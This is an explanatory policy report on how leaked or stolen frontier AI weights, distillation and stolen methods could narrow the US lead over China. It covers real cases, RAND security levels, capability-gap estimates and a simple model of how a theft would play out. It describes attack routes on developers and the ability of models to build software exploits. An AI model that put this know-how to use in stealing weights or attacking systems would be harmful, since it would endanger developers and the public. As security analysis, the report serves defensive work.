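# Leaked and stolen frontier AI models: effects on the US lead and on international tensions

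## What does it mean for a frontier model to leak or be stolen?

A frontier model is an AI model that is among the most capable in existence at a given time. American companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google lead in building them, and Chinese developers follow some months behind. A finished model is a very large file of numbers. Anyone who copies that file and has suitable machines can run the model without having paid for the research or computing that went into it. A leak or theft could therefore reduce the American lead in AI. It could also start a dispute between the United States and China, or between two other states, in which nobody can prove who took the file.

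### Weights, training and inference

The models in this report are mostly large language models, like those behind ChatGPT and Claude. They turn text into numbers, put the numbers through a long chain of calculations and produce new text one piece at a time. The weights are the numbers that determine how each calculation comes out. Before training they are more or less random, and the model produces gibberish. During training, which takes weeks or months, the developer feeds in enormous quantities of text and other data, measures how wrong the model's outputs are, and uses software to repeatedly adjust the weights so that the outputs become slightly less wrong. The finished weights contain everything the model can do, such as translating French or writing software. Running the finished model is called inference. Training and inference both need compute, meaning chips and the processing power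 they supply.

Training a frontier model is expensive, but each use of it costs very little. *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 study by the American research organisation RAND, cited training costs of $78 million for GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023, and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. Inference, or running the trained model, cost less than half a cent per thousand tokens (about 750 words, since some tokens are only fragments of words). At that price, the money that trained GPT-4 would have bought more than 15 trillion tokens of output. These figures are old estimates. A Greek-language news report published by Politis in December 2026, *Ευάλωτα σε κρατικές κυβερνοεπιθέσεις τα συστήματα της OpenAI και της Anthropic*, puts the cost of developing a comparable model in the billions of dollars.

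A frontier model is expensive to develop, but the file containing its weights is relatively small. RAND estimated that GPT-4's weights take up terabytes, which a few ordinary hard drives can hold. RAND still considered this size an advantage for defenders, because terabytes are harder to copy unnoticed than a few pages of notes.

According to RAND, someone who had the file would still need compute for inference and the model's architecture (the plan of how the calculations connect), which a skilled engineer might work out from the weights. A company that sells access to its model over the internet can watch for misuse, refuse requests and close accounts, but it has no such control over someone running a private copy. RAND called abuse of a model at this stage "eminently feasible", which is probably right for a small group with a narrow purpose. A state that wanted to use a stolen model across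 its economy or armed forces would need far more compute than RAND's short list might suggest.

### Four ways to gain from someone else's model

People in this debate use the word "theft" broadly. In April 2026, US senators introduced a Deterring American AI Model Theft Act, which concerns distillation, a practice that doesn't involve taking the model itself. Four kinds of event deserve separate names because each gives a rival something different.

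In a leak, a model's weights become public without the developer intending it. A Chinese laboratory can then download them, as can a start-up in Paris or the developer's competitors in San Francisco, and nobody can recall the copies. RAND observed that once a model is public, guarding particular copies of it no longer has any value.

When a model's weights are stolen, one party takes the file and keeps it for its own use, usually in secret. Any advantage goes to the thief alone, and the victim may not learn of the loss. In *Chinese Acquisition of AI Technology*, testimony to a commission that advises Congress on China, Lohn (2026) argued that until recently China had limited reasons to attempt this. Lohn, who leads research on AI and cybersecurity at Georgetown University, said the reasons were increasing as the best models began to offer a tactical advantage, above all in finding software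 flaws. He gave the example of Mythos, an Anthropic model that is good at finding such flaws and that the company was then withholding from general use. A foreign government can rent and test a model that is on public sale, but Lohn said China would have to steal Mythos to learn what it could do. If he is right, restricting access to a dangerous model makes some kinds of copying harder but gives a capable state more reason to steal the weights.

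Algorithmic insights are the methods and know-how that let a developer train better models, or train them more cheaply. A rival who obtains them still needs the compute to train a model, but can reuse them in later models. They are also harder to protect than weights, which RAND gave as one reason for concentrating on weights. An architecture is a small amount of information, many employees need to know it, and an engineer can leave the company and remember it. Some of this knowledge moves legally when researchers change employers. Lohn expects more of it to become copyable because companies are putting expertise that experienced teams once held in their heads into documents and databases, so that AI systems can use it.

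Distillation means training one model on the outputs of another. A rival sends the stronger model many questions through its ordinary service and uses the answers as training material. This transfers some of the model's abilities without giving the rival its weights. Alphabet (Google's parent company), OpenAI and Anthropic have all accused Chinese developers of doing this. It is unclear whether American law forbids it. Lohn reviewed the statutes on computer crime, copyright and economic espionage and found that none clearly prohibits it.

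### The record of leaks and thefts

According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review by more than 100 experts (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), there was no confirmed, publicly documented theft of model weights as of December 2025. That still appeared to be true of the leading developers' frontier models on 4 December 2026. But the lack of confirmed cases is limited evidence that no theft has happened, because a government that had stolen weights would have every reason to keep quiet, and a company that had lost them might not know or might prefer not to say.

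Leaks are easier to count. In 2024, RAND knew of one case, "and arguably two", in which a model among the most capable of its time had permanently left its developer's control. The first was LLaMA, a language model from Meta. Meta intended the weights for approved researchers, but in March 2023 they appeared online for anyone to download. The second was a model from the French developer Mistral that approached GPT-4's performance. Mistral's chief executive confirmed the leak in January 2024. Both models became available to everyone, so these cases are a poor guide to what a single state could do with a secret copy.

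Anthropic's leak of March 2026 exposed the source code of Claude Code, a programming tool that sends work to the company's models. The leak did not include the models' weights, and nobody could run Claude with the code alone. But Lohn noted that Chinese readers of the code would have found a routine that Anthropic used to spoil models trained to imitate its product. A code leak of this sort can reveal a company's defences to a rival even when the model itself does not leak.

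The closest thing yet to a theft of weights came in October 2026, when criminals twice broke into Fireworks AI, a California company that runs and adapts models for more than 10,000 business customers. Greig (2026), in *AI company Fireworks says hackers stole data, billing info during October breaches*, listed billing records, access credentials, datasets and "other AI-related data" among what they reached. 杨 (2026), in *Fireworks AI更新安全事件通报*, an account of the company's bulletin of 9 November, was more specific and included unfinished model weights belonging to a few customers. UNN's *Nvidia-backed startup Fireworks AI hacked for the second time in several weeks*, which relays reporting by Bloomberg, also mentions partly built models but places them in the first break-in, whereas the other two accounts put most of the exposure of customer data in the second.

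So at least one outsider has now gained access to a company's private weights. But these weights were unfinished and belonged to customers, and none of the three accounts reports that a frontier model was among them. 杨 describes a gang that wanted to resell access to AI services at its victims' expense, which does not require owning a model. The more useful lesson is that weights are also kept by hosting firms and the contractors those firms rely on. In the second Fireworks breach, an outside cloud provider's security failed.

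#### The Linwei Ding case

The best-documented theft of American AI technology involved know-how, not model weights. Linwei Ding, a Chinese national, joined Google as a software engineer in 2019. Between May 2022 and April 2023 he copied more than two thousand pages of confidential material to a personal account, according to the trial evidence summarised in the U.S. Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage*. The pages described Google's own AI chips, its systems of graphics processors, a specialised network card, and the software that makes thousands of chips work together as one supercomputer. They concerned the computing systems on which Google trains models more than its training methods.

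While still at Google, Ding talked with one Chinese start-up about becoming its chief technology officer and founded another, Shanghai Zhisuan Technology. He was fairly open with potential backers about the plan. In a November 2023 document, Zhisuan claimed experience with Google's computing platform and added that "we just need to replicate and upgrade it", according to the indictment as quoted in Mint's *500 secret AI files and a China startup*.

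In January 2026 a San Francisco jury convicted Ding on seven counts of stealing trade secrets and seven of economic espionage. The FBI hailed it as the first conviction on AI-related espionage charges. On 20 August, Judge Vince Chhabria overturned all seven espionage convictions but let the trade-secret ones stand, according to Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026). Economic espionage requires proof that the thief intended or knew that the act would benefit a foreign government, and the judge found too little evidence of that for the months in which Ding was taking the files. Ding did promise to help China reach the international level in computing infrastructure when he applied to a government talent programme in Shanghai. But he applied in late 2023, after the copying that the judge was considering, and that timing probably hurt the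 prosecution.

On 1 September Chhabria sentenced Ding to a day short of 12 months in prison and two years of supervised release, and ordered him to pay more than $189,000. NDTV Profit's *Who Is Linwei Ding?* reports that the standard range was zero to six months, which the judge thought too light for what he called a systematic and brazen theft. Ding is appealing his conviction, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*, and the Justice Department is appealing the loss of the espionage counts.

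On 19 October, before the appeals were decided, the State Department imposed sanctions on Zhisuan, the Chinese venture firm MiraclePlus and three MiraclePlus affiliates. It accused MiraclePlus of giving Zhisuan seed money, which the firm denies, according to The Straits Times' *US sanctions Chinese venture firm in Google AI secrets case*. China's commerce ministry called the sanctions "egregious" and said that the country's progress in AI had nothing to do with stolen secrets, according to AP's *China opposes US sanctions on five firms linked to ex-Google engineer* (2026). Prosecutors in this case had the suspect, his uploads and his company's own papers, but still could not secure a lasting finding of benefit to the Chinese state. They would normally have less evidence after an intrusion from abroad, with no employee to put on trial.

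### How well the developers protect their weights

RAND's study also supplied the scale people now use to judge the labs' security. RAND interviewed 32 experts, including 14 senior staff at frontier AI companies and six government security specialists. It sorted attackers into five classes by skill and resources, and defined five corresponding security levels, SL1 to SL5. A developer at SL1 can expect to stop only the least capable attackers. SL3 should be enough against criminals and other attackers without state backing. SL5 is meant to stop a leading state that has made stealing the weights a top priority. RAND presented the classes of attacker as points along a continuum, and its estimates of what each could do are rounded averages of expert opinion. A security level is therefore an estimate of which attackers a company could stop, and a low level doesn't mean that anything has been stolen.

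On 4 December 2026 the Financial Times, citing two unnamed people, reported that Anthropic and OpenAI were both at SL3 or just below it. Reuters, in an account carried by Daily Sabah, could not verify the report. Brianna Rosen, a former White House National Security Council official who has studied the two companies' practices, told the Financial Times on the record that they were "not even fully at Rand SL-3", which she said was well below the level needed against a highly capable state such as China. Gupta's *OpenAI and Anthropic systems vulnerable to Chinese and other government hackers* also describes a risk report that Anthropic published in August 2026. In it the company acknowledged that its protections were not sufficient against sophisticated insiders or state hackers using advanced methods, and said it did not believe any leading developer had reached the necessary level. This admission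 is stronger evidence than the anonymous rating, because a company has little to gain by overstating its own weakness, although doing so may help it ask for government support. According to Politis, OpenAI told the Financial Times that protecting its models was a core priority and that it used several layers of defence.

The same week, the US National Security Agency warned that undisclosed discoveries by leading AI companies posed a "significant threat" to encryption, though it said in a joint statement with other US officials that the risk was not immediate or widespread. An intruder who gained access to a laboratory's research as well as its weights might obtain such discoveries, which would matter to an intelligence service even if it never ran the model.

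Developers could protect their models better, and the objection is mostly that doing so slows people down. Rosen named three measures, each of which hinders the staff who improve the models: cutting systems off from outside networks, controlling suppliers more tightly, and giving fewer employees access. According to the account of her remarks in World Journal's *FT：Anthropic、OpenAI系統安全防禦不足 遭中國駭客入侵風險高*, the slower pace has a real economic cost and weakens a company against its competitors. Commercial models also have to be available online around the clock, which limits how far a developer can isolate them. RAND was somewhat more hopeful, because most uses of a model do not require anyone to read out the full weights. A developer can therefore put the weights behind interfaces that resist copying while much of the work continues.

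The American lead is a matter of months, so the length of any remaining delay from tighter security matters a good deal. Security that delayed every new model by several months would give up much of that lead, whereas a delay of a few weeks might be worth accepting. A company that tightened its security first would also lose ground to its American rivals before it lost any to China. Anne Neuberger, a former deputy national security adviser, said the laboratories "should frankly be required to do a lot more". A requirement that bound all of them would at least remove the disadvantage of going first.

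## How large is the US lead, and what is it made of?

Researchers usually measure the US lead by finding an American model that the best Chinese model can match and counting the months between their releases. If a Chinese model released in June does as well on a set of tests as an American one released the previous December, China is six months behind. Estimates made this way in 2026 range from about three to ten months, mostly because researchers differed in what they compared and how.

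### General capability

The tests are mostly benchmarks, which are fixed sets of problems with known answers. Many studies compare open-weight models, whose developers let anyone download the weights, with closed models, which people can use only through the developer's service. This is also a rough comparison of China and the US, because nearly all leading Chinese models have been open-weight while the leading American ones have stayed closed.

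Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, combines many benchmarks into a single Capabilities Index, on which OpenAI's GPT-5 of August 2025 has 150 points. For each day from 1 January to 28 May 2026, it took the best open-weight model and found the last date on which the leading closed model was not clearly better. The average gap was four months, or eight points on the index. This test is generous to open models. Epoch AI recalculated the scores many times from random resamples of the benchmark results, and counted an open model as having caught up if it scored higher in at least 5% of them. When it required the open model's actual score to be higher, the gap grew to six months.

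Epoch AI found that the best score has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, so the eight points equal about seven months of progress. People usually quote the four-month figure, but it is better read as the low end of the range.

Epoch AI has an older estimate for Chinese models alone, with data up to December 2025. They had trailed American models by an average of seven months since 2023, with gaps ranging from four to 14 months. The longest gap was the time it took a Chinese model to pass GPT-4. At the end of 2025, no Chinese model had passed o3, which OpenAI released that April.

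The US government does its own testing through the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department. In spring 2026 CAISI estimated that DeepSeek V4 Pro, a Chinese model, was about eight months behind the frontier. The Beijing company Z.ai released GLM-5.2 in June, and it was probably the best open-weight model in the world at the time. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) found that it performed about as well overall as OpenAI's GPT-5.2, which was six months older.

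Officials give similar estimates but seldom explain them. David Sacks, formerly the White House's lead adviser on AI, said in June 2026 that the United States was six to nine months ahead, according to Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate*. Lohn said in April that Chinese models had tended to be about half a year behind. President Trump said in an interview quoted in Axios' *Behind the Curtain* that "we're beating China by a lot".

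### Hacking ability

The gap in hacking matters separately because Lohn thinks hacking ability is what has made the best American models worth stealing. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) has tested models' hacking ability since 2023. In July 2026, its *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* put GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro four to seven months behind the frontier. AISI had earlier measured a gap of six to ten months for open-weight models released between January and September 2025.

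AISI used two kinds of test. The first was a set of 70 short tasks, each needing a particular skill such as finding a flaw in a website, and each model got five attempts at every task. GLM-5.2 did about as well as Anthropic's Opus 4.6, which was four months older. In the second kind, the model had to break into a simulated network on its own. One of these tests was a 32-step attack on a simulated company with about 20 machines, which would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got only as far in this test as Opus 4.5, which was nearly seven months older, and DeepSeek V4 Pro did worse than an American model that had not been at the frontier even when it came out. AISI gives the network results less weight because it has few such networks. The networks also have no defenders trying to throw the intruder out, whereas a well-protected company would have them.

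CAISI also matched GLM-5.2 with Opus 4.6 on hacking, so two governments' testers independently found a four-month gap. But in April 2026, Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had made two of the largest jumps in hacking ability that AISI had seen, and GLM-5.2 matched neither model. AISI said its result could not be used to predict whether open-weight models would make similar jumps.

Some evidence that they could came in the autumn, with Z.ai's next model, GLM-5.3. On 30 September Anthropic published tests that it said showed hacking abilities in the same class as those of its own Mythos model, and it complained that GLM-5.3 had weak safeguards (Ahmed, 2026, *Anthropic claims popular Chinese AI model has Mythos-class hacking abilities*). Anthropic had given selected partners access to Mythos Preview in April, so if the claim is right, China had a comparable model that anybody could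 download in under six months. The claim calls for some caution because Anthropic campaigns for tighter export controls on China, but it is also awkward for a company to announce that a free product matches the one it has been withholding as too dangerous.

Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, a running list of its research, has a slightly longer estimate from 16 October: GLM-5.3 performed at the level closed models had reached six to seven months earlier. It also lists a 29 October report on attacks built from published security fixes. Software makers often publish the code for a fix some time before users receive the update. GLM-5.3 turned such fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks on six releases, at about $1,000 each, and the attacks needed only one click from the victim. The lag in months is a poor guide to the danger, because a model half a year behind can still do a lot of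 damage.

British and American testers found Kimi K3, a Chinese model from Moonshot AI, well behind the leading American models at hacking, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. The model's weights were due for release at the end of July. CAISI warned that its own estimate was preliminary and came from a single benchmark of 41 tasks.

### Why the estimates disagree

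GLM-5.2 is a good example because so many people tested it. Z.ai said that its coding ability lay between those of Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8, which were among the newest American models. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) used a commercial index and found that GLM-5.2 matched an American model from 3.4 months earlier. CAISI said the gap was six months. These estimates conflict, most likely because some tests are much easier to prepare for than others.

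The table gives CAISI's percentage scores for GLM-5.2 and for Mythos Preview, which was tested with Anthropic's outer layer of safeguards switched off.

| Benchmark | Task | Open to the public? | GLM-5.2 | Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OTIS AIME 2025 | School competition mathematics | Yes | 98.6 | 99.5 |
| GPQA Diamond | Graduate-level science questions | Yes | 91.4 | 92.9 |
| SWE-Bench Verified | Fixing faults in real software | Yes | 75.3 | 89.6 |
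| PortBench | Rewriting a program in another language | No | 41.7 | 80.1 |
| ExploitBench | Building attacks on the Chrome browser's engine | Yes | 21.4 | 57.2 |

The two models score about the same on the mathematics and science tests, but the American model scored nearly twice as high on PortBench, which CAISI wrote and has not published. Developers can train a model on public test questions, on purpose or by accident, which could explain why the gap is smaller on the mathematics and science tests. But ExploitBench is public too, and the gap there is almost as wide as on PortBench. Some of the apparent equality must come from tests that have become too easy, because when both models score above 90%, their scores can't differ by much.

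*How far behind are open models*, a 2026 analysis on the forum LessWrong, looked at the same problem across 17 benchmarks. It measured how long after a closed model first passed a given score an open model passed the same score, usually in steps of five percentage points. Open models were four to six months behind on public benchmarks and eight to ten months behind on private ones. The results for Chinese models alone have been almost identical since mid-2024. The private figure may be somewhat too high. Testers who want to keep their questions secret often run Chinese models through outside hosting companies, which can degrade performance slightly, and some American developers have had partial access to two of the supposedly private tests.

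Another measure of the lead comes from Arena, a website where people compare two models' answers and vote for the better one. Stanford University's *AI Index* for 2026 found that the top American model was only 2.7% ahead there in March 2026, according to Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper. The percentage is hard to interpret because Arena ratings, like chess ratings, have no natural zero. For a model rated 1,500, 2.7% is about 40 points, which on a chess scale means winning around 56% of the time. Voters therefore saw little difference between the two models on everyday questions, but their votes are weak evidence of whether a model can work alone on a hard problem for several hours.

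Capabilities also jump with each new model, so any estimate of the lead in months is somewhat arbitrary. A Chinese model usually falls between two American ones in capability. In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, scaling01 notes that matching the Chinese model to the stronger one understates the gap and matching it to the weaker one overstates it, and prefers to fit smooth lines to both countries' results.

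None of these methods can count models the tester has not seen. Epoch AI includes only models with enough public test results, and American developers sometimes hold back their best ones, which would make the real lead longer than the measured one. Chinese developers may be holding models back as well. Alex Stamos, a former head of security at Facebook, told Axios it was "quite possible they have things privately that are really, really good". The best Chinese model also isn't necessarily open-weight. In Epoch AI's data from last spring, Moonshot's open-weight Kimi K2.6 ranked first among Chinese models with 151.6 points, but Alibaba's closed Qwen 3.6 Max Preview had 150.2, a difference well within the margin of error. If Chinese companies start to keep their best models closed, as Anthropic believes they are doing, comparing open models with closed ones will become a less reliable way to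 measure China's progress.

For the general ability of released models, the estimates that rest on stricter tests mostly fall between six and nine months.

 

It is less clear whether the gap is closing. AISI found that it narrowed in hacking ability between 2025 and mid-2026, while the LessWrong analysis found that it had been growing since DeepSeek released its R1 model in January 2025.

### Compute

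Everything so far concerns model capability, which is the part of the lead that a theft of weights would transfer. The thief would get one model, as it was when copied. The United States also has more compute, which the theft would not transfer.

Anthropic's *2028* (2026), a policy paper on the rivalry with China, cites an analysis of company plans projecting that Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips, would produce 4% as much computing power as the American company Nvidia in 2026 and 2% in 2027. These figures cover only two companies, so they don't measure the two countries' shares. They leave out the chips that Google and Amazon design for themselves and the American chips that Chinese developers manage to use. The paper also gives a country-level estimate that the United States would have about 11 times as much compute as China's AI sector if Washington tightened its export controls.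 China would then hold about 8% of the combined total.

China's present share is presumably higher than that, because the controls do not keep all American chips out of Chinese companies' reach. US prosecutors have charged three people, including a co-founder of the server maker Supermicro, with diverting $2.5 billion worth of servers to China. Alibaba and ByteDance reportedly train their best models on American chips in South-East Asian data centres, which is legal because the controls cover the sale of chips but not their remote use. The House of Representatives passed a bill to close that gap in January 2026, but the Senate had not passed it by May.

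Beijing has also turned down some chips it could have had. The US loosened its controls in late 2025, but the commerce secretary told the Senate in April 2026 that China had not bought any of the newly permitted chips. Lohn attributes this to a policy of building up Chinese chipmakers even if this causes shortages. A later section covers how many copies of a stolen model China could run on the chips it has.

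### Algorithmic insights and talent

Outsiders cannot measure the companies' algorithmic insights directly, but comparing a model's score with its training compute gives a hint. By Epoch AI's estimates, Moonshot trained Kimi K2.5 with less than a tenth of the compute that OpenAI used for GPT-5. Kimi K2.5 came out less than six months after GPT-5 and scored within two points of it. The estimate for GPT-5 is speculative, and distillation may explain some of the result. Even so, Moonshot's methods were probably not far behind OpenAI's.

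Anthropic argues that such efficiency cannot make up for a shortage of chips in the long run, because finding better methods takes experiments that require compute. The side with more chips should therefore also discover more. Stolen weights would reveal some of an American developer's methods, such as the architecture. They would not include the failed experiments, the training data or the training software, all of which a rival would want for building the next model.

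Talent is probably the smallest part of the lead. Anthropic competes with Chinese laboratories, yet it calls their researchers world-class and says that a lack of compute holds them back. Lohn writes that Beijing has used both generous recruitment programmes and coercion to compete for researchers, and that American policies that put off foreign researchers have helped it. He also thinks the United States has a good record of keeping the foreigners who do come. A leaked or stolen model doesn't transfer any of these researchers to China, though it might make a Chinese laboratory a more attractive place to work.

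### Use, and the argument about what the race is for

A country can have the best models and still use AI less than its rival does. Chen Jing, of a Beijing research institute, told Global Times that the American advantages were chips, foundation models and capital, while China's were its large market, its industry and its range of applications. The Chinese armed forces can already use AI without stealing a frontier model. They are buying commercial models and, according to Anthropic, using DeepSeek's to coordinate swarms of unmanned vehicles and to support hacking.

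Lohn thinks American and Chinese companies have different goals. American companies want the most capable system, whatever it costs, hoping to build one that can replace much of the workforce and improve itself. Chinese companies want wide use, and offer free models that are good enough for many purposes. Prices and adoption fit this view. In AISI's tests, a long hacking run cost about $85 with Opus 4.6, an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro. Amazon's cloud service now offers GLM-5.3, and Lohn notes that even major American companies use Chinese models, because they can run them on their own servers.

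If Lohn is right, Americans who measure only capability may overlook the contest that China is trying to win. A stolen frontier model would also help China less than they fear, since a cheap model that runs on modest hardware suits its strategy better. But a chip shortage would produce much the same behaviour, because a company without enough chips to train the largest models will naturally sell small, cheap ones. Anthropic quotes Chinese executives who worry that the shortage will make them fall further behind, which suggests that at least some of them want to compete on capability.

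The political scientist Jeffrey Ding goes further and argues that adoption decides national power. On his account, the countries that gained most from earlier general-purpose technologies were those that spread them through the whole economy, and inventing them first mattered less. If he is right, having or losing a lead of six to nine months would matter little, because that spread can take decades. Anthropic ranks capability first but concedes that China could overcome a capability deficit if it adopted AI faster at home and sold it more widely abroad.

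Ding's argument seems weaker for AI research and hacking. If each model speeds up work on the next, as Anthropic expects, a small lead could grow before the slower process of adoption has had time to matter. In hacking, an intelligence service could give a new model to a few hundred trained operators in the week it arrived, whereas a factory takes years to reorganise its work to benefit from one.

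## How would a stolen model narrow the lead?

People who fear the theft of a frontier model argue that one successful intrusion could cost the United States a lead that took years to build. Written out in full, their argument has five premises:

1. American developers are some months ahead of Chinese ones.
2. A model's abilities are in its weights, so whoever copies the weights has the abilities too.
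3. A capable state could get hold of the weights of a leading American model.
4. It would have enough compute to put the copy to serious use.
5. It could build on the copy, and so would not fall back as soon as American developers moved on to a better model.

If all five are true, one theft could remove most of the lead and keep it from coming back.

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, described the starkest scenario in *Lock Down the Labs*, part of *Situational Awareness* (2024). If China stole a model that could do AI research by itself, he wrote, "any lead the US had would vanish." He didn't think this was true of the models available then, and said that GPT-4's weights would do little for China without the methods behind them. *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Lifland, Larsen and colleagues, 2025), a month-by-month scenario of the near future, makes a theft of this kind a turning point.

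Others make the argument with more conditions. Writing for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, Covino and Delaney argue in *Helping the AI Industry Secure Unreleased Models is a National Security Priority* that American investment and export controls could preserve or even widen the lead, but only if the companies can protect their models. In *High-Risk AI Models Need Military-Grade Security*, the political scientist Arnold (2025) names espionage as one way China could be first to human-level AI, but says China might also get there more or less on its own. Representative Ro Khanna wrote in September 2026 that theft could erode the lead "with the stroke of a keyboard".

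Khanna is right that the US could lose its lead quickly, since copying a file takes far less time than training a model, but the loss might not last. The US leads by roughly six to nine months on the stricter tests, and Anthropic concedes that its protections would not stop the most sophisticated state hackers. How much a theft would narrow that lead depends on how useful the copy remained over time and on whether the thief had enough compute, which the next section covers.

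### One stolen snapshot

Simple arithmetic can illustrate the effect, though the assumptions here are invented and the result is not a forecast. Suppose American developers improve their models at a steady rate and release each one as soon as they finish it. A rival improves at the same rate but is L months behind. The rival then steals the best American model and starts using it immediately, but learns nothing from it about how to build a better one.

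Suppose a rival is L months behind the US when it steals the leading American model. The theft reduces the gap to zero, but the stolen model doesn't improve while American research continues, so the rival is one month behind after one month and two months behind after two. After L months, the rival's own research produces a model as good as the stolen one. The stolen model is then of no further use to the rival, and the gap is back to L months. Because the gap grows linearly from zero to L, it averages L/2 over that period.

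| Lead before the theft | Gap on the day of the theft | Average gap until the old lead returns | Average gap over the first year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 months | 0 | 2 months | 3.3 months |
| 6 months | 0 | 3 months | 4.5 months |
| 9 months | 0 | 4.5 months | 5.6 months |

The last column includes the months after the old lead has returned. On these assumptions, a theft shortens the average lead over the year by 0.7 months if the lead was four months, and by 3.4 months if it was nine. The loss is about five times as large for a lead just over twice as long, because the stolen model is further ahead of what the rival already had and stays useful for longer.

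The benefit would be even smaller than these figures, because the thief would need time to get the model running. If that takes two months and the rival was six months behind, the copy will be only four months ahead of the rival's own best model when it enters service, and it will be useful for only four more months. This delay cuts the total benefit by more than half.

The illustration also assumes that the rival has a strong research programme of its own, because otherwise the gap would keep growing past L. Toner (2026) told the Senate Judiciary Committee that Chinese AI scientists and engineers were genuinely innovative, and that it would be a mistake to make policy as if Chinese advances came only from theft. If she is right, a theft would add a few months of benefit to a programme that stays close to the frontier anyway. But a thief would also need good engineers to build on a stolen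 model, so her point makes the fifth premise more plausible.

### Stealing a better model, or stealing more often

Developers usually release a model a few months after getting internal results, according to a footnote in *AI 2027*. For example, DeepSeek's R1, released in January 2025, was competitive with OpenAI's o1, which had come out only a month earlier. *AI 2027* argues that the true gap was wider than a month, because OpenAI had probably been working on o1 for many months and presumably had something as good as R1 well before o1 came out.

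Suppose a rival is six months behind the best American models on the market and steals an unreleased one that is three months ahead of them. The rival then has the same model as the American developer and a better one than any American customer can buy. American products catch up with the stolen model after three months, and the rival is back to six months behind them after nine. Over those nine months, the US lead, measured by released models, averages a month and a half. If the stolen model had already been on sale, the lead would have averaged three months, and the theft would have narrowed it for only six months.

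Covino and Delaney are therefore right to call unreleased models the main risk. A thief who wants a model for hacking may not need a lasting advantage. An intelligence service could use a stolen model for three months to get into foreign networks, and might still be inside them long after the model was out of date. Lohn notes that the American companies also hold a backlog of thousands of newly discovered software flaws, which makes them more tempting targets. An attacker can use a flaw until somebody fixes it on the target machine.

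A rival could also steal repeatedly. If it took the newest American model every three months, it would never be more than three months behind, and on average only half that, however large the lead had been. *AI 2027* casts doubt on this strategy, because the victim would notice the first theft and tighten its security. In its scenario, the Chinese government thinks it can succeed "perhaps only once", so it has to choose between stealing the current model and waiting for a better one, at the risk that the company's defences improve in the meantime. A real government that saw things this way might well wait, so the lack of any confirmed theft so far is only mildly reassuring.

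A determined thief might get a second chance, because improving the victim's security could take many months. Dean (2025), in *Security Forecast*, a supplement to the scenario, expected the leading American companies to reach level three of RAND's five security levels in 2026, which was about right if the Financial Times' anonymous sources in December are correct. He expected them to need about another 12 months to reach level five, even if the government made it a top priority. However, simple measures such as cutting the data centres' outside connections could make copying a very large file much slower within weeks.

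The most doubtful assumption in the illustration is that the rival does not improve the stolen model. The rival can keep training the weights just as the developer could. If it improves the model at half the American pace, the gap grows by half a month every month, so a six-month lead takes a year to rebuild. If it matches the American pace, the gap does not grow at all and the lead is never rebuilt.

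The thief may struggle to improve the stolen model at even half the American company's pace. The thief would lack the training data and software, and the company's next model may come from a new and larger training run, for which the old weights are little help. Further training would probably bring quick gains at first and then smaller ones, so the stolen model would likely improve somewhat but not keep up.

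### Methods last longer than models

A thief who got into a company's systems might take its methods as well as the model. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), RAND's follow-up to its study of model weights, contrasts weights, which are useful straight away, with algorithmic insights, which give the thief a "generative advantage" that carries over to each new model.

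One example is reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's judgements of its answers. If a rival had obtained this technique before its inventors published it, the rival would not have had a new model to run immediately, but it could have made every language model it trained from then on much more usable.

An insight moves the rival's whole research programme forward. The benefit lasts until the insight goes out of date or the rival would have discovered it anyway. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues call this period the insight's shelf life, and think it can be anything from weeks to years. In the earlier illustration of a rival six months behind, a stolen snapshot puts the rival an average of three months ahead of where it would otherwise have been, for six months. Methods that advanced it by only two months, but stayed useful for a year and a half, would give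 it twice as much benefit in total.

Aschenbrenner valued such methods much more highly and thought they could easily be worth 10 to 100 times as much compute. That looks too high for the present lead. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues cite an estimate that, for language models evaluated from 2012 to 2023, better methods halved the compute needed for a given level of performance about every eight months. At that rate, a rival that acquired six months' worth of methods could get the same results with about 60% of the compute, and one that acquired nine months' worth would need a little under half. Either saving would help a country short of chips, but both are far less than a tenfold gain.

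Aschenbrenner assumed almost the same rate, a factor of about three per year, not including some further gains that he counted separately. At that rate, a tenfold advantage takes about two years of progress to build, and a hundredfold advantage takes about four. He expected American laboratories to be years ahead by default, but current measurements put them months ahead. He also expected them to invent a new way of training models that their rivals would need. Training models to reason was an obvious candidate, but DeepSeek released R1, a reasoning model, a month after OpenAI released o1, so that breakthrough did not hold China back for long.

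American methods may leak to China all the time. Dean expected about 2,000 people at the leading American company to have broad access to its methods through 2026. He assumed that up to 1% of such people, or up to about 20, were passing information to China, a rate he based loosely on the number of spies in the Manhattan Project. The percentage is a guess, but if it is anywhere near right, the US has a lead of six to nine months despite years of leaks. Better security might then widen the lead, and the theft of one more method would make little difference to it.

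A smaller state or a criminal group that couldn't train a large model would have little use for stolen methods, but Brass-Gershovich and colleagues point out that it could sell them to someone better equipped.

### When the model speeds up research

Aschenbrenner's claim that the lead would vanish was about a model that does AI research. Companies already use their models to write code and run experiments for the next generation of models. If a model makes this work much faster, its owner's lead over everyone who doesn't have it grows. A thief would get the same faster research and could use it to build newer models.

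If a company's model speeds up its overall progress by a quarter and a rival has no such help, the company makes 15 months of progress at the normal pace in a year while the rival makes 12, so the lead grows by three months. If the model doubles the company's pace, the lead grows by 12 months. If the rival stole the model, it would close the existing gap and prevent this growth, provided it could do research on the same scale.

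A rival half a year behind already has its own models to speed up its research, so it gains only the difference between the stolen model and its own best one. That difference is small if each generation of models helps researchers only a little more than the last, but large if the help increases steeply from one generation to the next, as *AI 2027* assumes it will.

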